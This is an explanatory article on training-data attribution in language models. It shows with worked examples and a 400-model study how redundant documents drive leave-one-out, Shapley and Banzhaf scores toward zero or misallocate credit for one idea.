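# Redundant training data and whether an idea in a model has a single source document

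## What it means to ask where a model's idea came from

Training-data attribution measures how much particular training examples contributed to what a trained model does. It descends from statistical work on outliers, in which analysts studied how far a single odd observation could shift a fitted line. People now use it to debug models, clean datasets, price data or look for the origin of a false answer. With large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of documents, people usually want to know which document a model's claim came from.

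For many claims, the training data holds hundreds or thousands of texts that convey the same thing, and deleting any one of them leaves the model's answers almost unchanged. Asking where such a claim came from assumes that it has a single source document, but whether it has one source, many or none depends a good deal on what "came from" means. Attribution methods define the phrase in several exact ways, which do not always agree.

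### Comparing two models

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide the making of a model into three steps: somebody chooses training data, a learning algorithm turns the data into a trained model, and somebody evaluates the model. Everything apart from the data counts as part of the algorithm, including the network's design and the training settings. Attributing a behaviour to data means keeping the algorithm fixed, changing the data, and comparing evaluations of the two resulting models.

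For that comparison, the evaluation has to yield a number. The measurement function takes a model and returns this number, such as the probability the model gives to a certain statement, or its loss on a test sentence (a penalty that grows as the model gives the sentence a lower probability). *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the phrase "behavior of interest" for the same role, and *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) extends the measurement function to properties of the whole model, such as accuracy or fairness. A document's influence is therefore always relative to a particular measurement. For example, a restaurant review may affect a model's answers about that restaurant but not its arithmetic.

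The oldest measure of this sort is leave-one-out influence: remove one document, train again, and subtract. Write D for the dataset, z for the document, D − z for the dataset with that one document missing, θ(D) for the model that results from training on D, and m for the measurement function. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of z as

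Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D − z)).

If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.90, and a model trained without document z gives it 0.87, the influence of z on that statement is 0.03. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces this method to regression diagnostics of the early 1980s and says its strengths include being understandable to a layperson and working with any kind of model. Its obvious weakness is that scoring each of n documents requires training n + 1 models, and most organisations lack the resources to train even one of the largest models.

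Randomness in training makes it harder to isolate the effect of a document z. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and a difference between the model with z and the model without it may have nothing to do with z. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging. Ley and colleagues define leave-one-out influence as the difference between two averages over training runs, with and without z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead compare the whole spread of outcomes. In a small regression problem, they found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that an averaged score describes what the training recipe would tend to produce from other data, while somebody who asks about an idea in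 a particular model wants to know about that model. Their method fixes every random choice, so that only the data can change the result.

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers often estimate leave-one-out influence with an influence function. This method uses gradients to calculate how fast the measurement would change if one document's weight were reduced by a vanishingly small amount, then extends that slope in a straight line to the point where the weight is zero. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared such estimates with actual retraining and found good agreement for logistic regression and poor agreement for neural networks. They traced most of the gap to a difference in what the two methods measure. On a neural network, the influence function approximates the effect of removing the document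 while keeping the model close to its present parameters and predictions, whereas retraining starts over and may produce a different model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives two reasons why the classical interpretation fails for modern networks: there may be no unique response to the removal, and developers typically stop training before it converges.

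### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Slightly reducing a document's weight, deleting it, and replacing it with something else are three different interventions. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) define a separate quantity for each: the rate at which a metric changes as the document's weight varies around its present value, the change in the metric after removal, and the change when one mixture of data replaces another. They argue that an estimate of one does not support a claim about another. This distinction matters in practice when ideas are redundant. Suppose a developer removes ten thousand cookery pages and adds ten thousand pages from elsewhere to keep the corpus the same size. If some of the new pages repeat the cookery advice, the experiment may well show less change than removal alone would have shown, and both figures would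 be correct because they measure different interventions.

People who have only a finished model cannot rerun its original training, but they can train it a little further, with and without a given document, and compare the results. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "sensitivity" for what this comparison measures and "contribution" for what retraining from scratch measures. A document can score high on contribution and low on sensitivity because, as Matlin and colleagues observe, a model that already has an ability may gain little from more training on the texts that first gave it that ability.

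### One idea in many wordings

"Never put a loaf in the fridge" and "bread keeps better in a cupboard than in the cold" share few words, but both convey the idea that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. Roughly, a language model has this idea if, across many phrasings, it gives a high probability to statements that express it and a low probability to statements that deny it. Training data is redundant when the same idea is available from more than one document, and there are at least five kinds of redundancy.

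- Exact copies repeat a text character for character, as when forty newspaper sites run the same syndicated column on storing bread.
- Near-duplicates have almost the same wording, by some stated threshold of similarity. A forty-first site runs the column with a new headline and without its last paragraph.
- A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words: a blogger who has read the column retells it in her own way.
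- An independent restatement owes nothing to the column. A baker writes down what he has noticed in thirty years of selling bread.
- The advice may also follow from other facts without anyone stating it. One text explains that bread goes stale largely because its starch recrystallises, which happens fastest a few degrees above freezing, and another gives the usual temperature of a refrigerator.

Software that compares strings will find copies and near-duplicates but miss most other texts that express the same idea. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes near-duplicate web pages as a kind of oversampling, because nearly the same page enters the dataset several times. Each added copy gives the idea more weight in training but makes any single copy less necessary.

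How much redundancy a dataset contains also depends on the measurement function m. If m is the probability of the column's opening sentence, word for word, the newspaper sites probably matter most and the baker's notes hardly at all. If m covers the advice in any phrasing, every document in the list is a candidate, so an idea can have dozens of sources even when a particular wording of it can be traced to one.

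### Documents that cause and documents that support

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities use "attribution" to mean different things. A corroborative attribution links an output to a document that supports it, as a citation does. The document may lie outside the training data, and it would support the same output from any other model equally well. The paper gives three common tests of support: the output appears word for word in the document, is a valid paraphrase of something in it, or follows logically from it. A contributive attribution links an output to a training document that was important to the model in producing it, judged by comparison with a model trained without that document.

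A document can easily support a model's output without having contributed to it, or the reverse. An encyclopedia article that appeared after training may support a claim but can't have influenced the model, and attribution methods sometimes flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the output. Redundancy makes the difference between support and contribution larger. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about storing bread, and its training data includes the forty-one newspaper pages, the blog post and the baker's notes, all of which support the answer. If the model would still give that answer with any one of them left out of training, then a test that looks for a changed answer would find that none of the forty-three contributed. Tests of support also miss the fifth kind of redundancy, because each test examines a single document, and neither the text on starch nor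 the one on refrigerators entails the advice alone.

Such a test can measure changes in the wording of the answer or in its meaning. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document led the model to answer "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original string might change a good deal while the claim stayed the same. If the model instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", it would have lost part of the claim, and the test of meaning they propose would count the document as contributive. They note that earlier attribution work measures the loss. The test of meaning suits questions about ideas better, but because it gives only a yes or no, it misses documents that shift the model's probabilities without changing its answer.

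### When every document scores zero

Two constructed cases isolate the problem. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study a model of learning in which training examples fall into groups and one example is enough for the learner to cover its whole group. If every group has at least two members, leave-one-out influence is exactly zero for every example, even though losing a whole group would do real damage. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) contains a similar result for a small trained classifier. Removing any one point from a cluster of two or more did not move the decision boundary, and only the point that formed a cluster by itself got a nonzero score.

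Real documents are less interchangeable than this. Bai and Zhi say that none of their assumptions holds literally for real data, so scores in a language model should be near zero more often than exactly zero. Their explanation still applies, because the value of an example depends on which other examples are present, and leave-one-out influence measures that value only when all the others are present.

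Adding up the documents' individual scores does not show their joint effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The standard influence function misses this extra effect because, as Ley and colleagues show, its score for a group is the sum of the individual scores. If forty-three documents each score zero, the group scores zero too, even if together they are the whole reason the model has the idea. Measuring the joint effect requires either removing the group and retraining, or using a rule for dividing credit such as the Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over all the orders in which the documents could be added. *Data Shapley* (2019) uses this rule to value training data.

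Anyone who concludes from a column of near-zero scores that the idea has no source is conflating three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that the training data contains no source for the idea, so the model would have it whichever documents one removed. Single-document scores cannot establish this. One would have to train a model without any of the documents that carry the idea, in all five kinds, and find that it still had the idea. Because documents can imply the idea without stating it, it is hard even to tell when they have all been removed.

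The question may also have several equally good answers. In that case, the model got the idea from its training data, and removing all the relevant documents would remove the idea. But many smaller sets of those documents would each have been enough to produce it, and nothing singles out one set as the source. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined and disagree about what to count as the cause.

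The remaining claim is that an answer exists but nobody can measure it, because each document's effect is small enough to disappear in the noise of training. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the desired margin of error, so measuring an effect ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that took 2,550 training runs to measure leave-one-out influence directly for 50 examples, even with only 1,024 training sequences and GPT-2 small, a language model tiny by present standards. Better methods can ease the difficulty. With the random choices in training held fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom predicted how a fine-tuned language model's losses would change after random 1% subsets of its training data were removed. Their predictions had a 0.97 correlation with the true losses, while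 earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Ley and colleagues argue that leave-one-out influence may be "ill-defined" because removing one example among billions is unlikely to produce any statistically significant change. This is an argument about whether the influence can be detected. Their formula, a difference between two averages, has a definite value however small it may be, and enough training runs would reveal it. In Bai and Zhi's model, by contrast, the zeros are correct, and more runs would only confirm that removing an example makes no difference while the other members of its group remain.

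## One idea in a hundred documents: a worked example

How much we can learn about a document from a near-zero score depends on how the documents combine, which nobody knows in detail for a real corpus. In an artificial example, we can specify how they combine and calculate every measure exactly, without training a model.

Let D be a set of n documents that all convey the idea that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, and let the rest of the training data be fixed. For any subset S of D, let v(S) be the measurement function's value for a model trained on the rest of the data plus S, minus its value for a model trained on the rest alone. With no documents v is 0, and a value of 1 means that the model has the idea completely. We subtract because a model trained without the idea may still give a yes-or-no statement about bread a probability of one half. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal,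 Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) makes a similar adjustment for classifiers, rescaling accuracy on a balanced two-way task so that the 50% expected from guessing counts as zero.

In this notation, the leave-one-out influence of a document z is v(D) − v(D − z), and the effect of removing the whole group is v(D).

### When any one document is enough

Suppose that any one document teaches the idea fully. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains at least one document and 0 if it is empty. With n = 1, the leave-one-out influence of the only document is 1 − 0 = 1. With n = 2, removing either document leaves the other in place, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for every larger n. Removing all n documents takes v from 1 to 0, so the group's effect is 1 even though its members' scores sum to 0.

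Agarwal and colleagues faced the two-document version of this problem when they designed a market for data. If two sellers offer identical data, leave-one-out pricing pays both nothing, however useful the data is to the buyer. The market needs a rule for dividing the payment, and they took one from game theory.

Game theorists had studied the general form of the problem long before. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in which every coalition of players either wins outright or has no power. *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) catalogued all those with up to four players. Here the documents are the players, and a coalition wins if the model trained on it has the idea. Shapley also devised a rule for dividing what a coalition earns. The players join one at a time in some order, and each player's credit is the change in v when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average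 credit over all possible orders.

Three documents A, B and C can be ordered in six ways: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Whichever document comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the two after it change nothing. A comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6 = 1/3. With n documents, each comes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n.

One can reach the same figure without listing orders. The general formula is

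φ(z) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + z) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of D that does not contain z, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of z to S, meaning the change in v when z joins. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the documents in S come before z. When any one document is enough, the marginal contribution is 1 if S is empty and 0 otherwise, so only one term survives, and it equals 0! × (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n.

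The Banzhaf value averages the same marginal contributions with different weights. It counts every subset of the other documents equally:

β(z) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S + z) − v(S) ].

The other n − 1 documents have 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets, and adding z makes a difference to only one of them, the empty set, so z's Banzhaf value is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For two documents this is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. For five it is 1/16, and for a hundred it is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, compared with a Shapley value of 0.01.

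The two values differ because they weight subsets differently. The Banzhaf value weights every subset of the other 99 documents equally. Most of these subsets contain about fifty documents, so the value mainly reflects what a document adds when the model already has the idea. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, so the empty set has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/2⁹⁹. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) recommends the Banzhaf value for training data because it is more robust to randomness in training. However, it is hardly more informative than leave-one-out for dividing credit among many copies of one idea.

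### The four axioms

Many rules could divide credit among documents. People who favour the Shapley value usually justify it as the only rule that satisfies four particular axioms.

- Null player: a document that never changes v, whichever other documents are present, gets no credit.
- Symmetry: if two documents would make the same difference to every set that contains neither of them, they get equal credit.
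- Linearity: if one adds two measurements together, a document's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for each. Its credit for the model's answers to two questions about bread, for instance, is its credit for one answer plus its credit for the other.
- Efficiency: the credits of all the documents sum to v(D).

Efficiency follows from lining the documents up. In any order, v starts at 0 and ends at v(D), so the changes add up to v(D), and averaging over orders preserves that total. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* gives three axioms instead of four, but its efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing. It requires that any group of players that accounts for the whole of v receive the whole payoff between them, which leaves nothing for anyone else.

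Researchers disagree about which axioms matter for data. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes null player and symmetry as the fairness axioms that any sound method should respect, and cites arguments that efficiency is unnecessary and that linearity is mainly a technical convenience. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024), however, explores what one gains by relaxing symmetry. Under symmetry, a newspaper column and a word-for-word copy of it receive equal credit if they have the same effect on the model, no matter who wrote the column.

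Wang and Jia argue against requiring efficiency because many uses of data values depend only on their ranking. A developer looking for mislabelled examples, for instance, wants to know which points score lowest, and multiplying every score by ten would not change that. But the total matters when the aim is to measure how much of an idea each document accounts for. When any one of a hundred documents is enough to teach the model the idea, the leave-one-out scores sum to 0 and the Banzhaf values sum to 100/2⁹⁹, so both rules leave practically all of the model's knowledge of the idea unassigned.

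Leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value both satisfy null player, symmetry and linearity. Wang and Jia place both in a family called semivalues, the rules that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency. The Shapley value is also a semivalue, and efficiency singles it out. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, a version of the paper that proposed data Shapley, list only null player, symmetry and linearity. They are wrong, as stated, that these three conditions fix the formula up to a constant multiplier, and wrong to object that leave-one-out scores fail to meet them.

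### When the model needs several documents

A model may not pick up an idea from a single mention. Suppose it learns the idea exactly when at least k of the n documents are present, so v(S) is 1 if S contains at least k documents and 0 otherwise. Take n = 5 and k = 3, with documents A to E.

A sufficient set is a set of documents that produces the idea without any of the others. The smallest sufficient sets here have three members, and there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 of them: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE. A removal set is a set of documents whose joint removal makes the model lose the idea. Removing two documents leaves three, which are still enough, but removing three leaves only two. The smallest removal sets are therefore the same ten triples, and nothing in the example favours one triple over another.

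Each document's leave-one-out influence is again 0, because the remaining four are enough. For the Shapley value, the document that joins third in each order gets all the credit. Any given document is third in 24 of the 5! = 120 orders, so its share is 24/120 = 1/5. For the Banzhaf value, a document makes a difference when exactly two of the other four are present, which is true of six of the sixteen subsets, so its value is 6/16 = 0.375. The five Banzhaf values sum to 1.875, nearly twice the effect of removing the whole group.

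If all five documents are necessary (k = n = 5), however, removing any one of them destroys the idea. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out influence of 1, and the five scores sum to 5 even though there is only one idea. In general, the sum is n when k = n. The table gives the results for five documents at every possible threshold.

| Documents needed (k) | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest removal sets |
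|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 5 sets of one | 1 set of five |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 10 sets of two | 5 sets of four |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 10 sets of three | 10 sets of three |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 sets of four | 10 sets of two |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 1 set of five | 5 sets of one |

The Shapley value is 0.2 in every row because the five documents are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to sum to 1. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't distinguish between five documents that would each have been enough alone and five that were all needed. The Banzhaf value doesn't either, since it is 0.0625 in both cases.

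*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same point about AI models working together in one system. If two models behave identically and either alone does the job, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet an operator could switch off either one without loss. In a simulated system with a dominant model, a clone of it and a specialist, the clone received high credit and the specialist little, although only the specialist's behaviour could not be reproduced by the others. The paper concludes that Shapley values are suited to sharing rewards but not to detecting redundancy, and the table supports this for documents.

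Leave-one-out distinguishes the last row from the rest, but it gives the same 0 whether the model has one document to spare or four. The size of the smallest removal set distinguishes these cases. At k = 3, deleting A and B has no visible effect, but C, D and E then each have a leave-one-out influence of 1. One philosophical measure of responsibility is also based on how many documents one must delete before a given document becomes decisive.

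### When each document adds a little

Thresholds are a crude picture of learning. More plausibly, each document that repeats an idea moves the model part of the way towards it, and later documents have less left to do. Suppose each one closes 5% of whatever gap remains. The first takes v from 0 to 0.05. The second closes 5% of the remaining 0.95, which adds 0.0475 and brings v to 0.0975. The third adds 0.0451. After m documents, the remaining gap is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so

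v = 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

With 14 documents v passes one half, with 50 it is about 0.923, and with 100 it is about 0.994.

Removing one of the hundred documents increases the gap from 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00592 to 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.00623. Each document's leave-one-out influence is the difference, about 0.0003, and the hundred scores sum to about 0.031. Removing all hundred documents together lowers v by 0.994, about 32 times that sum.

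Another way to measure a document's effect is to add it to training data that contains none of the hundred. Every document then scores 0.05, and the scores sum to 100 × 0.05 = 5. This sum is about five times the group's actual effect and exceeds 1, the maximum value of v.

Deleting one document from the full corpus does lower v by 0.0003, and adding one to a corpus with none does raise it by 0.05. The errors come from multiplying these figures by a hundred. Added one at a time, the documents raise v by 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and so on, down to 0.0003 for the last, for a total of 0.994. The leave-one-out sum is too low because it uses the smallest of these amounts for every document, and the sum of first additions is too high because it uses the largest. Whenever documents have diminishing returns, the sum of leave-one-out scores can't exceed the group's effect, and the sum of first additions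 can't fall short of it.

With increasing returns, the errors are reversed. When all five documents are necessary, adding one alone has no effect and removing any one eliminates the effect, so the first additions sum to 0 and the leave-one-out scores sum to 5. With a threshold of three out of five, both sums are 0, even though the five documents together produce the effect. Whether a sum of individual scores is too high or too low therefore depends on how the documents combine.

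The error also grows with the number of documents, because repeating the idea strengthens it in the model but lowers the sum of the leave-one-out scores. With 200 documents instead of 100, v rises only from 0.994 to 0.99996, but the scores sum to about 0.0004, which is about 2,700 times too small.

The Shapley value avoids both errors for the group as a whole. The documents are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of v(D), or 0.994/100 ≈ 0.0099. Averaging what a document adds over all possible orders gives the same result, because the document is equally likely to be in any of the hundred positions and the amounts added at those positions sum to v(D). Each document's Banzhaf value is about 0.0041, closer to what a document adds when fifty others are present, and the hundred values sum to 0.41.

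But Shapley values don't predict the effect of removing only some of the documents. The table compares the actual fall in v with the two sums.

| Documents removed, out of 100 | Actual fall in v | Sum of their leave-one-out scores | Sum of their Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0031 | 0.0994 |
| 50 | 0.0710 | 0.0156 | 0.4970 |
| 90 | 0.5928 | 0.0280 | 0.8947 |
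| 100 | 0.9941 | 0.0312 | 0.9941 |

For the effect of removing ten documents, the leave-one-out sum is nearly right and the Shapley sum is 25 times too large. Someone who asked a developer to delete ten pages, expecting the model to lose a tenth of its confidence in the idea, would see almost no change. Shapley values divide the documents' joint effect among them, so a document's share doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

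Diminishing returns also shorten the calculation. For a hundred real documents, the exact formula would require training a model on each of 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, which is more than 10³⁰. Ghorbani and Zou instead draw random orders, add the data one point at a time, and average the improvements. Later points tend to add less, so in each order Ghorbani and Zou stop once performance is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's and count the remaining points as adding nothing. In the 5% example with a tolerance of 0.01, one could stop after 81 documents and skip the last 19.

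### Unequal documents, other knowledge and noise

The documents are interchangeable in all of these examples. Suppose instead that D contains the newspaper column on storing bread, the text on why bread goes stale, and the text that gives the temperature of a refrigerator. The column is enough by itself, but the other two are enough only together.

Every leave-one-out score is 0, because removing any one document leaves the idea in the model. The column's Shapley value is 4/6 = 2/3, because it gets the credit unless both of the other texts come before it, which happens in two of the six orders. The text on staling gets the credit only if the text on temperature comes first and the column last, which happens in one order, so its value is 1/6. The same reasoning gives the text on temperature 1/6. Each of the smallest removal sets consists of the column and one of the other two texts.

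These shares depend on the rest of the training data. A large corpus surely gives the temperature of a refrigerator in many other places, and if it does, the text on staling is enough without any other document in D. The column and the text on staling then have Shapley values of 1/2 each, and the text on temperature has 0. The share for the text on staling has tripled, though no document in D has changed. Ghorbani and Zou regard such dependence as desirable, but it means that even an exact Shapley value isn't a permanent property of a document.

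A document can also weaken an idea. A page that recommends keeping bread in the refrigerator might lower v. Its Shapley value would then be negative, and the other documents' values would sum to more than v(D). When Ghorbani and Zou used patient records from 22 British health centres to predict colon cancer, they found that one centre's data had a noticeably negative value.

The examples also leave out the randomness of training. Suppose that v varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. Measuring a leave-one-out influence of 0.0003 with a standard error of 0.0001 would then require averaging about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. The group's effect of 0.994 would be clear from one run with all hundred documents and one with none. Ilyas and Engstrom's objection to averaged scores applies here too, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) raise it against Shapley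 values based on retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. Also, v(S) ignores the order in which a model reads its documents, but a method that follows a single run can credit them step by step.

Wang and Jia measured how strongly noise affects the scores. They took 20 small photographs from a standard image dataset, five of them with wrong labels, and repeated the valuation five times with different random seeds. They then measured how well the rankings agreed between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. The more stable scores were not always better for finding mislabelled examples. On that task, the Banzhaf value did better on average than the Shapley value on eight of thirteen datasets, worse on four, and equally well on one.

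They say the Banzhaf value is stable because it weights all subsets equally, whereas a rule that puts heavy weight on a few subsets is vulnerable to errors in those subsets. They prove that, of all semivalues, it tolerates the largest worst-case disturbance before two data points swap places. For 20 points, their formulas give tolerances for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf in the ratio of about 1 to 13 to 512. The guarantee covers only pairs of points whose average effects differ at every subset size, so it does not apply to two copies of the same column, which have identical effects.

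The Banzhaf value can also be estimated efficiently. Wang and Jia train models on random subsets of the data, each of which includes any given point with probability one half. A point's score is the average performance of the models trained with it minus the average performance of those trained without it, so every model helps to score every point. If any one of a hundred documents is enough to teach a model the idea, practically every subset will contain some of them, and the experiment will show no difference between models with a given document and models without it. If each document were instead included with a probability of one in a hundred, about 37% of the models would have none of the hundred, and the effect of adding the first one would be visible.

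## Four hundred language models trained on random parts of a corpus

In the bread examples, the way documents combine was given. With real text, researchers have to train models on different selections of documents and compare the results. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did an early direct measurement of this kind in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) from each of three standard collections of English text: news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and Wikipedia (Wiki40B:en). For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a different random quarter of those documents. The models had about 112 million parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small.

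### Models with and without a document

For any given document, about 100 of the 400 models trained on it and about 300 did not. Zhang and colleagues compared how well the two groups predicted text. At each point in a text, a model receives everything up to that point and outputs the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest probability under the model. Its accuracy is the share of tokens it predicts correctly.

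Write acc(S, y) for the accuracy on text y of a model trained on a random subset S, and E for the average over subsets and over the randomness of training. The counterfactual influence of a training document z on y is

infl(z → y) = E[ acc(S, y), when S contains z ] − E[ acc(S, y), when S does not contain z ].

Counterfactual memorization is the special case in which the text to be predicted is z itself:

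mem(z) = infl(z → z).

If models that trained on a news report predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models that did not predict 35%, the report's counterfactual memorization is 0.25. Later papers often call this quantity self-influence, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "cross-influence" for the effect of one document on another.

The same 400 models score every document in the collection. Leave-one-out influence would require about two million models, and Zhang and colleagues say that a single pair of runs is too noisy to be useful anyway. To check whether 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents with separate groups of models, and the rankings already agreed closely with 96 models in each group. Datamodels, which fit a formula to the results of many such subset experiments, have required as many as 300,000 models for one image dataset.

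On RealNews, the models correctly predicted 47.59% of tokens in articles they had trained on and 31.09% in a validation set of articles kept out of training. A model should predict an article it never trained on about as well as a validation article, so the average memorization score should be close to the difference, about 0.165. The difference is almost the same for C4 and Wikipedia. Individual scores can be compared with this average.

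### Low scores and duplicate texts

Unusual texts scored highest. A press notice in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65, and a pork soup recipe scored 0.58. Reports of particular events tended to come next, such as a story about a suspended Texas student at 0.28. Two articles about stock options in different companies were near the bottom, each scoring about 0.036, less than a quarter of the average. They followed the same template, with only the names, dates and prices changed.

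A low score has at least two possible explanations, however. The models may have learned the text from other documents, or they may never have learned it. A document that models predict with 90% accuracy after training on it and 87% accuracy without it scores 0.03, and so does one with accuracies of 5% and 2%. Zhang and colleagues separate these cases by also adding the two accuracies, which gives a measure of how easy the text is to predict. They found low memorization both among easy texts, which the models could predict without having seen them, and among the hardest texts, many of which were badly formatted or in foreign languages. Judging whether an idea is redundant therefore requires knowing how well the models do without the document, as well as the difference between the two accuracies.

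To test the effect of duplication, Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for pairs of articles with a normalised edit similarity above 0.7. This measure is higher when fewer changes are needed to turn one text into the other. Of 2.01 million articles, about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate by this standard. Among those, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39), as expected from the bread examples.

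In a linear fit, the number of near-duplicates accounts for about 15% of the variation in score, which is the square of the correlation. Difficulty and unusual formatting presumably account for some of the rest. The search for near-duplicates compared only wording, so an article with none may still report an event that fifty other papers described in their own words, and its score may be low for that reason.

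Zhang and colleagues compared C4 with a version from which other researchers had removed about 3% of the documents as near-duplicates, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. The cleaned version still contained many placeholder pages from a school alumni site, identical except for the names of the person and the school. Four of these pages had scores between 0.02 and 0.04. They remained because their similarity was close to the threshold for removal.

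### From one news report to another

Memorization concerns a document's effect on a model's predictions of that document's own text. Finding where a prediction about other text came from requires counterfactual influence, which Zhang and colleagues calculated for every pair of a training document and a validation document.

Every training article had close to zero influence on a validation article chosen at random, and the researchers report that most validation articles are like this. Yet the models correctly predicted nearly a third of the tokens in such articles, while an untrained model would get almost none. So the models learned a great deal from the training data as a whole, even though no article made a noticeable difference by itself.

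A few validation articles did have one or two strong influences. Zhang and colleagues print four pairs, chosen to illustrate different levels of influence. The last column of the table divides the influence by the training article's memorization score.

| Training article and validation article | Influence | Memorization of the training article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text at two versions of one web address | 0.378 | 0.378 | 100% |
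| Almost identical reports on two websites about a book by the former pope Benedict XVI | 0.121 | 0.165 | 73% |
| Two differently worded reports of one ice hockey match, with long passages in common | 0.067 | 0.144 | 47% |
| Two reports of a turkey recall, one with far more detail | 0.036 | 0.209 | 17% |

In the first row the two scores must be equal, because an article's influence on an identical text is the same quantity as its memorization. In the later rows, the ratio falls as the articles share less wording. Four hand-picked pairs can't establish a general law, but they suggest that the measure responds to this overlap. The turkey reports describe the same event, and anyone who had read one would know the main facts in the other. But much of the longer report consists of package sizes, lot codes and product codes that do not appear in the shorter one, so learning them would not help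 a model predict the shorter report.

Templated texts were also common among the pairs with low influence, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to many similar training examples that "split the influence". The turkey reports instead belong with pairs that resemble each other only superficially, such as through a shared opening or a standard phrase naming the same government agencies.

Articles that scored above 0.4 on memorization tended to have less influence on the validation set than those just below. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the higher-scoring articles were low-quality text that would not help to predict anything else. A useful article could also show no influence because the validation set, which was much smaller than the training set, had nothing on its subject.

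Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 24,576 articles written by Grover-Mega, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on RealNews. The strongest influences were about half as large as before. These figures measure how a training document changed the small models' ability to predict Grover's articles, so they are at best indirect evidence about where Grover got the material. The analysis also used only the first two million RealNews documents, whereas Grover had trained on the full dataset.

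### A quarter of the corpus instead of all of it

Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of removing a document from the full corpus. Zhang and colleagues instead trained each model on a random quarter of the corpus, which leaves out most copies of any repeated text. Their scores therefore measure what a document adds to a much smaller and less redundant collection.

If any one of n copies is enough to teach an idea, a copy matters only in subsets that contain none of the other n − 1. Each of the other copies is absent with probability 0.75, so a copy's score is 0.75ⁿ⁻¹. If each subset instead contains half the corpus, the score is 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf value.

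| Copies of the text | Deleting one from the full corpus | Random quarters | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |

A text with one duplicate loses all its leave-one-out influence, but only a quarter of its score in the experiment that trained each model on a random quarter of the corpus. This fits a remark by Zhang and colleagues that their measure mainly distinguishes among examples with few duplicates. A developer who used their scores to predict the effect of removing a page from the full corpus would probably get far too high an estimate for a page with one or two duplicates.

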